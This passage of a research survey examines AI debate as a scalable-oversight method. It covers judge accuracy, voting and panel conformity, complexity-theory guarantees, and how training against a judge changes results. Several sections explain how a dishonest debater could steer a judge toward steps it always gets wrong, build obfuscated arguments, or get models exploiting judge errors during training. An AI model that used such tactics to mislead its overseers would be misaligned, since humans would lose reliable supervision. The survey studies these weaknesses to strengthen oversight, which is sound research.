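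The damage was greatest when both solutions were wrong. On programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge's verdicts in these cases were 11% accurate after debate and 62% after consultancy. The judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions without any arguments, 39% after consultancy, and 90% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had reached from the solutions alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

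The May paper instead attributes the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous tasks in the benchmark. A review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but the test required one date fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge approved their programs, but both programs and the judge's approval were scored as wrong.

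Errors of this kind must account for some of the result, but probably not all of it. The February post describes the benchmark as already partly cleaned, and a bad answer key should also have hurt consultancy. The May paper argues that it hurts debate more because debaters point out such discrepancies. It is unclear how much of the 51-point difference would remain on a sound benchmark. The difference also comes from a minority of cases, since both GPT-5 solutions were correct in 82% of the programming rounds.

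The one condition in which debate beat consultancy suggests that argument quality matters too. On logic puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, with one proposer and a critic, the GPT-5 judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When each debater wrote four speeches and submitted the highest-scoring one, the judge's accuracy rose to 80.1% after debate and fell to 75.0% after consultancy. The same selection slightly favoured consultancy on the easier programming tasks. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines where debate stops working.

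Letting a judge look up facts can also backfire. In a small experiment with older Llama models, an honest and a dishonest debater argued over 106 questions about fictional countries. Only the debaters had read a description of each country, but the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. Each question had three debates, and the experiment used the same transcripts for each limit on the number of fact-checks.

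| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The increase is clear for the larger judge. For the smaller one, only the increase with two checks is much bigger than chance would explain. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes occurred because the fact-checking model denied a true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the model answered no.

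In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge instead confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater's conclusion. A judge who tests claims therefore still needs to choose the ones that decide the question and have a reliable way to test them. With 20 checks allowed, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

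## Can voting or a panel make up for weak judges?

Voting can make up for weak judges if each judge is right more than half the time on the question and the judges make different mistakes. Otherwise it adds little or lowers accuracy. In the experiments so far, people who had read a debate came close to meeting both conditions, while panels of copies of one model did not.

### How a majority vote changes accuracy

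Suppose three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives:

P(majority right) = 3p² − 2p³

Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a majority that is right 64.8% of the time. At 45% each, their majority is right only 42.5% of the time, which is worse than asking any one of them. If each judge is right with probability p, a three-judge vote changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so voting helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below. By the Condorcet jury theorem, this effect grows with the size of the panel, so seven judges at 60% reach 71.0% and seven at 45% fall to 39.2%.

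Even when the conditions hold, it takes many weak judges to match one much better judge by voting. A vote among three judges is at most 9.6 percentage points more accurate than one of them alone. It takes 17 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time to match a single judge who is right 80% of the time, and about 41 to match one who is right 90% of the time.

Adding weak judges to a strong one can also make the verdict less accurate. If three judges err independently, and one is right 80% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, their majority is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the strong judge alone. If votes are weighted, the best weights are proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. That gives 1.39 for the strong judge and 0.41 for each weak one, so the strong judge always outvotes the other two. A developer who knows which judge is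 best may therefore gain nothing from a small panel.

### Why shared errors remove the gain

If three judges always make the same mistakes, their vote is only as accurate as one judge. Model judges may make the same mistakes because they learn from similar data, and copies of one model are most at risk. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) cites Kohli's finding that panels of model judges have far fewer effective votes than members. The title of Kohli's paper gives the figures as nine judges and two effective votes. By the usual formula for averages, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so nine judges are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44.

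Judges who don't copy each other can still tend to make the same mistakes if they find the same questions hard. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer looks better. Each judge averages 60%, and on any given question their mistakes are independent. Three of them voting reach 97.2% on the first half and 21.6% on the second, for an average of 59.4%. With seven judges, the average falls to 56.2%. Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading questions more than it raises accuracy on the others. The 64.8% from the simple calculation applies only if every judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so a developer can't tell from a judge's average accuracy whether a panel will help.

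### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining human judges. To test voting, they reused verdicts that people had given alone after reading a debate, rather than running a separate experiment. They sorted these verdicts into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. A different sorting could have changed the voting results.

| Human judges | Unit counted | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
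|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gain of 19.4 points is significant for both kinds of vote (p = .028). It compares group votes before and after debate, so it measures what debate added to a group's verdict, not what voting added to a single person's. The groups came from a pool of 324 people, who individually were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. Plain voting improved on that by about 4 points and weighted voting by about 7, but with 72 groups the standard error is nearly 6 points. Weighted voting reached the right answer in 47 groups and plain voting in 45, so weighted voting ranks as the most accurate protocol by a margin of two groups.

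The results fit the calculation for independent judges, which predicts that a majority vote of three people who are each 58.6% accurate will be 62.8% accurate. The groups reached 62.5%. The calculation also explains why debate seems to help groups more than individuals. Near 50%, each point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a three-person vote. Individuals gained 13.0 points from the debate, so the predicted gain for groups is 19.5 points. There are too few data to prove that people's mistakes were independent, but there is no sign of a large shared error across the whole set of questions.

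Shared errors do appear when the groups are split by belief. In groups where most members held the true general belief about the topic, plain voting was right 83.3% of the time after the debate. In groups where most held the false one, it was right 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate. The debate changed many minds in these groups, but the typical member was still right less than half the time, so voting couldn't help.

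Discussion did not significantly improve on the verdicts people had reached alone. Among the 127 people who discussed the debate with each other, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points among the 105 people who talked with two models, one arguing for each answer, but the gain was not statistically significant. As in consultancy, people in both groups became more confident, here by about 5 points, without a matching gain in accuracy.

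Verdicts given before any discussion with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more accurate than either kind of vote, but only 27.6% of people were that confident.

### Panels of models

The model panels had three or seven judges. In most of them, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief, either true or false. One side always outnumbered the other by one judge.

| Model panel | Judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
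|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 3 | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Plain vote | 7 | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Weighted vote | 3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Weighted vote | 7 | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Discussion, consensus required | 3 | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Discussion, no consensus required | 3 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, no consensus required | 7 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, different models | 3 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
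| Discussion, different models | 7 | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for voting and required consensus count one verdict per panel, while the other rows count each judge's verdict separately. Debate did not significantly improve any of these panels, and seven judges were not significantly more accurate than three at the end of any protocol.

The design explains much of this. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half, so panels that always followed their majority would score 50%. Three-judge panels that voted came close to following their majority every time. They were right 95.5% of the time when the majority held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when it held the false one. Adding four more copies with the same split of beliefs gives the panel no new source of information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how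 panels would do if their errors were less systematic.

Weighting by confidence worked poorly here because the models' confidence followed their assigned beliefs. The models were about 10 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. Weighted seven-judge panels scored higher than the other Claude panels, but they had the same advantage before the debate.

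Requiring consensus gave the worst result, with accuracy falling significantly during discussion, from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Some of that fall may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, as about 16 of the 386 panels did. Discussion turned 24 right verdicts into wrong ones and 5 wrong verdicts into right ones, so failures to agree could account for up to two thirds of the 24 losses. In practice, a developer could send those cases to another judge, which would be better than accepting a false verdict.

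Discussion helped only when the panel combined different models. In diverse seven-judge panels, the judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion (p = .006). The debate had slightly lowered their accuracy beforehand, so they finished only 3 percentage points above their pre-debate answers. The judges' instructions also gave them different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of profiles helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with diverse panels, and a simple vote before the discussion might have produced the same gain with much less computation.

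### How discussion turns a majority into a consensus

Judges who discuss a case tend to adopt the view most of them already hold. In the three-judge Claude panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

This conformity would be useful if minority judges gave way mainly when they were wrong, but they did not. In the three-judge panels, they abandoned a true belief in 25.8% of cases and a false one in 17.7%. In seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive when the judges are all alike, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also give a less troubling explanation, that models hold to an assigned false belief more firmly than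 to a true one. The evidence for any asymmetry is weak, since the difference within three-judge panels is not significant. There is stronger evidence for the opposite pattern in diverse seven-judge panels, where minority judges abandoned a false belief in 27.8% of cases and a true one in only 11.1% (p < .001).

Shu studied the same process in judges with no assigned beliefs. Seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. There were no separate debaters. The right answers came from running each program against a full set of tests.

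After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. When the other judges were not evenly split, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority view of those judges. Before discussion, the panel was wrong on 24 programs, and in 16 of those cases the vote was split, which could have warned a developer. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously.

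Persuasion by argument explains little of the rise in unanimity. Shu repeated the first round with parts of the discussion removed, using the same 280 programs each time. Asking each judge to look again, without any information about the others, produced 79.6% of the rise. Showing judges the others' verdicts without their reasons produced 91.5%. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by about 4 more percentage points. Even when the verdicts shown were random, most of the answers that changed moved towards the side those verdicts favoured.

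These figures describe the easier cases, because only 291 of the 600 programs had a readable verdict from every judge in every round, and the judges were far more likely to have disagreed at the start about the rest. One model produced most of the unreadable verdicts, but Shu found the same rise in unanimity after excluding that model.

Losing disagreement matters because split votes show where a better judge would help most. Across all 600 programs, the panel's first vote was right 65.3% of the time when it split four to three, and 85.5% of the time otherwise. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. This corrected the panel's verdict on two programs before the discussion and none afterwards, because one vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. With only two corrections, the practical value of this check is uncertain.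 But a developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning has to record it before the judges talk or reconsider.

### When the models debate among themselves

Much of the research on combining answers comes from multi-agent debate, a different task in which no weaker judge supervises the models. That research is still relevant because it has asked how much of the method's success comes from the final vote alone.

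*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) attributes most of the gains to majority voting. According to the summary in *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), its theory treats each model's belief as a set of counts. A model with 4 counts for the right answer and 6 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.4. If it then sees five answers from models with the same belief, on average two are right and three are wrong. Its expected counts become 6 and 9, so its expected probability of being right is still 0.4. In any one debate the models may drift towards either answer, but their expected probability of being right stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

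The conclusion depends on the assumption that models respond to how often an answer appears, not to whether the argument for it is sound. Zhao and colleagues agree that debate adds nothing on average under that assumption, but they argue that some models do better. They argue that debate beats voting when at least one model proposes the right answer against a wrong majority and the final step selects it. They also subtract the cases where debate overturns a correct majority. For example, suppose a vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and at least one model proposes the right answer on 12 of the other 30. If debate gets 6 of those 12 right, finds one right answer that no model had proposed, and gets 3 of the 70 wrong, it gains 4 percentage points over the vote.

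Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can respond to good reasons. They took arguments for right and wrong answers, removed any mention of the answers, and matched the arguments for length. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the correct reasoning moved the model further towards the right answer than the faulty reasoning did. This is evidence against the assumption behind the martingale result, at least for the two models used in this test, which had 4 and 7 billion parameters. An older 3-billion-parameter model did not improve over rounds of debate, as the theory predicts.

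The gains from debate were small. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step to the models' first answers and to their answers after two or three rounds of debate, and the later answers scored about 2 points higher. With the smaller model, ordinary debate beat a vote over 20 independent answers by 3.2 points on average, but the lead falls to 0.8 points without 60 questions on one subject. On one mathematics benchmark, the larger model's groups often contained right answers that the vote had missed, yet debate still made the final result worse.

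### The right answer can be present and still lose

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds and then vote. They measured the oracle gap, which is the share of questions on which at least one copy gave the right answer minus the share on which the group chose it. The gap was largest for Ministral-3-8B on difficult arithmetic problems, where at least one copy gave the right answer on 53.0% of questions and the group chose it on 20.7%, a difference of 32.3 points. In the other five combinations of model and benchmark, the gap was between 5.7 and 24.3 points.

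Debate caused much of the damage in the worst case. When the ten copies revised their answers without seeing one another's, their vote was right 48.3% of the time, and the process took less than half as much computation as debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the oracle gap mainly to models adopting the majority's answer. That explanation doesn't fit this result, because Ministral did so less often here than in any other combination. It abandoned right answers 70% of the time after seeing its peers' reasoning, and the group ended up more divided than the copies working alone. Its peers' arguments seem to have disrupted its reasoning more than they made it conform.

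An oracle gap also overstates what a better judge could recover, because it counts lucky guesses. If ten models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 94% of the time. Nobody could reliably pick out the right answer, since nothing would distinguish it from the others.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, separate three steps that most experiments change together: whether any model produces the right answer (supply), whether a judge can tell it from the wrong ones (recognition), and the rule that turns the answers and the judge's opinion into a single choice.

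On 2,450 medical questions, a single answer from one model was right 39.9% of the time, a vote among five answers 41.1%, and a committee that discussed its answers 42.2%. The committee used more than twice as much computation as the vote. The right answer was among the proposed answers about 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the vote or the committee chose it. When the most common initial answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the committee still chose the most common one 73% of the time.

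Ji and colleagues measured recognition by having a judge rank the reasoning behind different answers without seeing the answers themselves. They then calculated how often it ranked correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning, with 50% being chance. The judge did worse than chance on questions where right answers were rarest, and improved quickly as they became more common. The pattern remained when every set contained two correct and six incorrect candidates, so it was not just a result of the judge seeing more correct ones. This suggests that good and bad reasoning are also hard to tell apart on questions few models can answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, right answers had to be even more common before the judge became reliable.

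In the third step, Ji and colleagues applied different selection rules to 81,390 fixed sets of answers. A majority vote chose correctly 63.8% of the time. A rule that combined how common each answer was with the judge's ranking chose correctly 70.8% to 71.0% of the time, mostly because it recovered correct answers that were outnumbered by a common wrong one. The majority vote used no judge, so the gain of about 7 points reflects both the judge's ranking and how the rule used it, although Ji and colleagues describe the comparison as changing only the selection rule.

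### When a panel can stand in for a better judge

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one judge to another. It works as a substitute for judge quality when judges mostly understand the arguments but sometimes misread one or guess, and others on the panel don't make the same mistake. It doesn't help when most of the panel doesn't understand the arguments. The right answer is then in the minority, and only a judge who recognises it can select it. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that judges also fail to recognise it on the hardest questions, so a better judge helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty, where the majority is wrong but the reasoning still shows which answer is right.

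For many judges, the protocol determines whether they are right more than half the time. Before the debate, the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right slightly less than half the time, and pooling their votes lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 43.1%. After the debate, most of them were right more than half the time, and pooling their votes appeared to raise accuracy by about 4 points. Voting therefore seems to have helped in this study only when it followed a debate.

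A panel can also help a developer decide when to use a better judge, provided its members vote before they talk. The developer could accept clear majorities and send close votes to an expert. This would reduce the amount of expert judging needed but not eliminate it, and it would miss errors that the whole panel shares. In Shu's experiment, 8 of the panel's 24 first-round errors were unanimous. Training a debater to win would reward it for finding more errors of that kind.

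## What do the theoretical guarantees assume about the judge?

The proofs assume that the judge can correctly check one small step of an argument, apart from random mistakes that repetition removes. On that assumption, a good protocol lets a very limited judge settle questions far too large for it to check alone, which is the strongest case for working on the protocol first. The guarantees fail if the judge gets certain steps wrong every time, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards those steps.

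### How a limited judge can settle a huge question

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge can take a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows this way, however long it takes. It can take very long, since a computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states before repeating one. One problem in PSPACE is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

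Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. A judge who reads what a single untrusted model has written, but can't question it, can decide only problems where the right answer has a short proof to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than this second class of problems, although nobody has proved it.

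Repeated halving shows why an opponent helps so much. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and states what the memory contained at the halfway point. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single step remains (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the judge checks it against the computer's rules. If Alice was truthful throughout, that step is correct whichever halves Bob chose.

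AI debate ends with a narrow question for a person to answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a call to an outside library, then to which version of the library the company has installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

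### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge must read, since human time is scarce. They define debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits the judge must inspect, across the question and transcript, to reach the right verdict. For every problem in PSPACE, this number grows only logarithmically with the input size n.

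Their method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a computation with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The judge could not read much less, because a question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n bits.

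These figures count bits, not human judgments. Checking a logic gate takes an instant, while deciding whether a library behaves as its documentation describes could take an hour. Alice still has to write out a million gates. A judge who reads so little also depends heavily on each reading, because nothing else the judge sees would reveal a mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the halving debate, Alice has to know the midpoint of a computation that may be too long to run. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit its opponent's limits with an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into many parts so that neither debater can tell which part is wrong.

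For example, suppose Alice claims that a number with a thousand digits is prime. Bob runs a fast test and learns that it isn't. Alice then offers 100 subclaims, each stating that no divisor lies in a particular range. Bob knows that one of them is false, but to find out which, he would have to find a divisor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers this large. If only one range contains a divisor, Bob guesses wrong 99 times out of 100. The debate then narrows to a step in the range Bob chose, where the judge correctly finds no divisor, so Alice wins, and a better judge would not change the result.

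Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen unprompted in debate experiments. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with far more computing power. Alice has to write out the whole argument step by step, and Bob can check each step as it appears. This works only if the whole argument is short enough to write out. For the software change, Alice would need to document how and why every piece of the code works.

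Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first described in 2025, keeps the division into subclaims but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides the claim, and Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low. In the prime number example, Bob can give every range a 99% chance of containing no divisor, which allows for one divisor somewhere. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so disputing any of these figures gains her nothing on average, and Bob wins.

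Some true arguments also lose. If the number is prime, each of Bob's figures is wrong by only one percentage point, too small an error for Alice to exploit. To win, Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can beat any opponent. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments, stable or not, with about as much computation as Alice uses, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

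The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines another weakness, which the protocol's designers had acknowledged. One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority, but questions to the judge can't establish that the evidence is independent. For example, ten studies that reuse one dataset may all be wrong because of the same flaw in the data.

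### The October 2026 protocol and its lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob either disputes one or objects that the argument depends too heavily on a few of them. If that objection is correct, Alice loses.

In their example, Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the assumption. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false subclaim. If Alice had said only 50 did, a single false subclaim would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance of catching it could be as low as 1 in 50.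 Bob would then object to the argument's sensitivity.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by ρ, which is about 4 when two thirds of the papers are said to agree. If the debaters divide subclaims in the same way through d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run. With five levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs give a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 9.5 billion checks.

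The new protocol's guarantee is also stronger, because honest play is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, and the guarantee against false claims holds only on average across questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can use the judge only by asking questions and receiving answers, the number of questions it needs grows at least as fast as ρᵈ. Designers may still reduce the constants, but for this class of problems, doing fundamentally better requires a further assumption about how judges behave, and therefore requires studying judges.

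Experiments have hardly tested this theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that most earlier experiments used questions about stories and simple protocols that broke arguments down very little. One small test, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, revisited the 2018 experiment in which debaters choose what an image classifier sees. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the models grew more capable, but debate did not. However, debate barely beat averaging the same judge's verdicts over random views of the image. The experimenters think the opponent mainly made the judge harder to exploit, and doubt that the narrowing described by complexity theory explains the result.

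### The judge as an oracle

All this theory models the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The proofs define the right answer to the original question as the one that follows from the oracle's answers to the smaller questions. They therefore guarantee that a debate reaches the verdict the judge would have reached after checking the entire argument. If that verdict would have been wrong, the debate's verdict is wrong too, even though the theorem still holds.

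Random error is the easier problem. If a judge is usually right on a question and its answers are independent, asking it several times and taking the majority answer makes a mistake less likely. Doubly-efficient debate allows for such a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the version in which Alice states the probability of each answer, and the judge tests a disputed figure by averaging repeated answers. The number of repetitions depends on a constant, K, which measures how strongly small changes in the answers affect the result. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula requires about 20 million answers to one question. Proofs often use far larger constants than they need, so a practical version might require many fewer.

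The harder requirement is that the judge's answers be independent, even when the same question is repeated. A person remembers the previous answer, and a language model often repeats it. Asking copies of one language model doesn't solve this. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between the errors of judges based on the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones.

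### Errors that repetition does not remove

A systematic error is one that the judge makes every time, so asking the judge again doesn't correct it. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of being one that the judge always gets wrong. The chance that the argument contains at least one such step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A developer who tested this judge on randomly chosen steps would measure 99% accuracy. But in a debate, the debaters choose which step the judge sees. If Bob can recognise a step that the judge will wrongly reject, he can defeat Alice's sound argument by disputing that step. He could defeat 63% of sound arguments with 100 steps, and 95% of those with 300. To keep the risk at 1% for 100 steps, the judge could make systematic errors on only about 0.01% of steps. Debate promises the most for long arguments, but these also give a dishonest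 debater the most steps to search for one the judge will get wrong.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are spread evenly and that the debater knows where they are. If the errors cluster in one subject, most arguments will contain none, but an argument within that subject may contain many.

There is some evidence that judges make errors of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about stories, and some explained their verdicts in writing. Those who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, although there were few explanations. No kind of reasoning they described protected them from the biases under study. Model judges also tend to err in one direction. In 14 of 20 sets of verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers.

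### Letting the attacker overrule the judge

In a May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions. Alice makes a claim, and Bob attacks it and may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. If a false claim depends on the judge's errors, Bob can correct them and Alice loses. The guarantee holds for debaters of unlimited ability, and Irving is less sure what happens with limited ones.

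If Alice's argument has 100 steps and ε is 1% of those steps, Bob can overturn one step. An argument that needs all 100 steps then always loses, even if it is sound. Alice could instead make three separate arguments of about 33 steps each and claim that at least two hold, since Bob can break only one. Like stability, this rule favors arguments with some redundancy.

The main difficulty is deciding which questions to count when estimating the share that judges get wrong. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people ordinarily face, but trained debaters could steer towards unusual questions from that 1%. A developer can observe which questions come up in debates, but would still have to assume that judges are rarely wrong on them. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that developers might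 compare ordinary judgments with slower and more expensive ones. They might also raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though he admitted this would base the figure on competitiveness rather than safety.

Wei Dai's comment also describes a case where the rule might reject almost everything. The answers relevant to one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could rewrite all the relevant ones without reaching the limit. Bob's full list of rewritten answers would also be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it arises. That copy would have to know in advance which answers to reject, and Irving doesn't yet have a way around this.

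### Juries with different blind spots

In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, likewise argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he suggests having a jury oversee the debate. He expects this to help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that it can make matters worse when they share a bias.

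The 100-step example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose three jurors vote on each step, and each has separate blind spots covering 1% of steps. The majority is then wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and the chance that it misjudges at least one step in an argument falls from 63% to about 3%. If the jurors instead share half of their blind spots, the chance is still about 40%. Adding more jurors with the same shared blind spots could not bring it below 39%.

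Voudouris, Witte and Akata address the problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they ask how well jurors' confidence is calibrated, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether people and models should serve together. They also argue that the worst claim a debater could steer towards is what matters, not the average one. Carro and colleagues' own jury tests measure average accuracy, since their debaters had to argue for fixed statements and couldn't search for a claim that the jury would misjudge. The results may therefore be a poor guide to a jury's accuracy against a debater that can search for such claims.

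### Which failures a protocol can repair

A protocol can compensate for a judge who lacks the time or memory to follow a whole argument, if the debaters can find the step that matters. It can also correct a systematic error that developers already know about, such as Gemma 3 4B's tendency to favour the first argument it read. A developer could show the model every debate in both orders and send the case to another judge whenever the verdict changed.

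If the judge makes a mistake at the final step, the protocol's result reflects it. Kenton and colleagues reviewed wrong verdicts on logic problems and found that most came from the judge's faulty reasoning. Further rounds could divide the disputed step into smaller ones, but the judge must eventually decide one correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate condition, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

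A protocol can sometimes get around a judge's false belief if the honest debater has another way to establish the answer. Take a judge who believes that exascale computers don't exist and has to decide whether the Frontier supercomputer is one. An honest debater could cite Frontier's measured speed and ask only whether it is greater than a billion billion calculations per second. The judge can answer that without giving up the belief, but has to trust the source of the measurement. If the belief leads the judge to distrust every available source, the protocol can't get around it.

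The oracle model also leaves out the effects of framing and context, because an oracle's answers depend only on the question. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Holland and colleagues point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true statements to present and in what order.

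## Does training against the judge change the comparison?

Training changes the comparison because the model adapts to the judge. On a fixed set of transcripts, a judge's errors matter only as often as they come up. Once verdicts become rewards, the model produces more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. A protocol that adds little accuracy at the start can then still be valuable if it limits this exploitation. Debate did limit it in the most thorough experiment so far, although a smaller experiment suggests that training the judge can have much the same effect.

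### Good judges of fixed answers can be poor trainers

*R-Align* (2026) compares two model judges whose accuracies on three standard benchmarks differ by at most 0.6 points. Each judge supplied the rewards for training a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose steadily under both judges, but under one, the model's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. One of the benchmarks, *RewardBench 2* (2025), comes with a warning that a high score on it is necessary for good training but not sufficient. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on that benchmark correlated negatively with how much the trained model improved. Accuracy on examples close to the training data predicted improvement better.

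The choice of judge still makes a large difference. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports training runs for computer-use agents in which a model judge gave the rewards and an automatic check recorded whether each task had succeeded. With one judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points as scored by the judge but by only 5.1 as measured by the check. With the SeekJudge system, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points, so the real improvement was nearly twice as large despite the smaller rise in the judge's scores.

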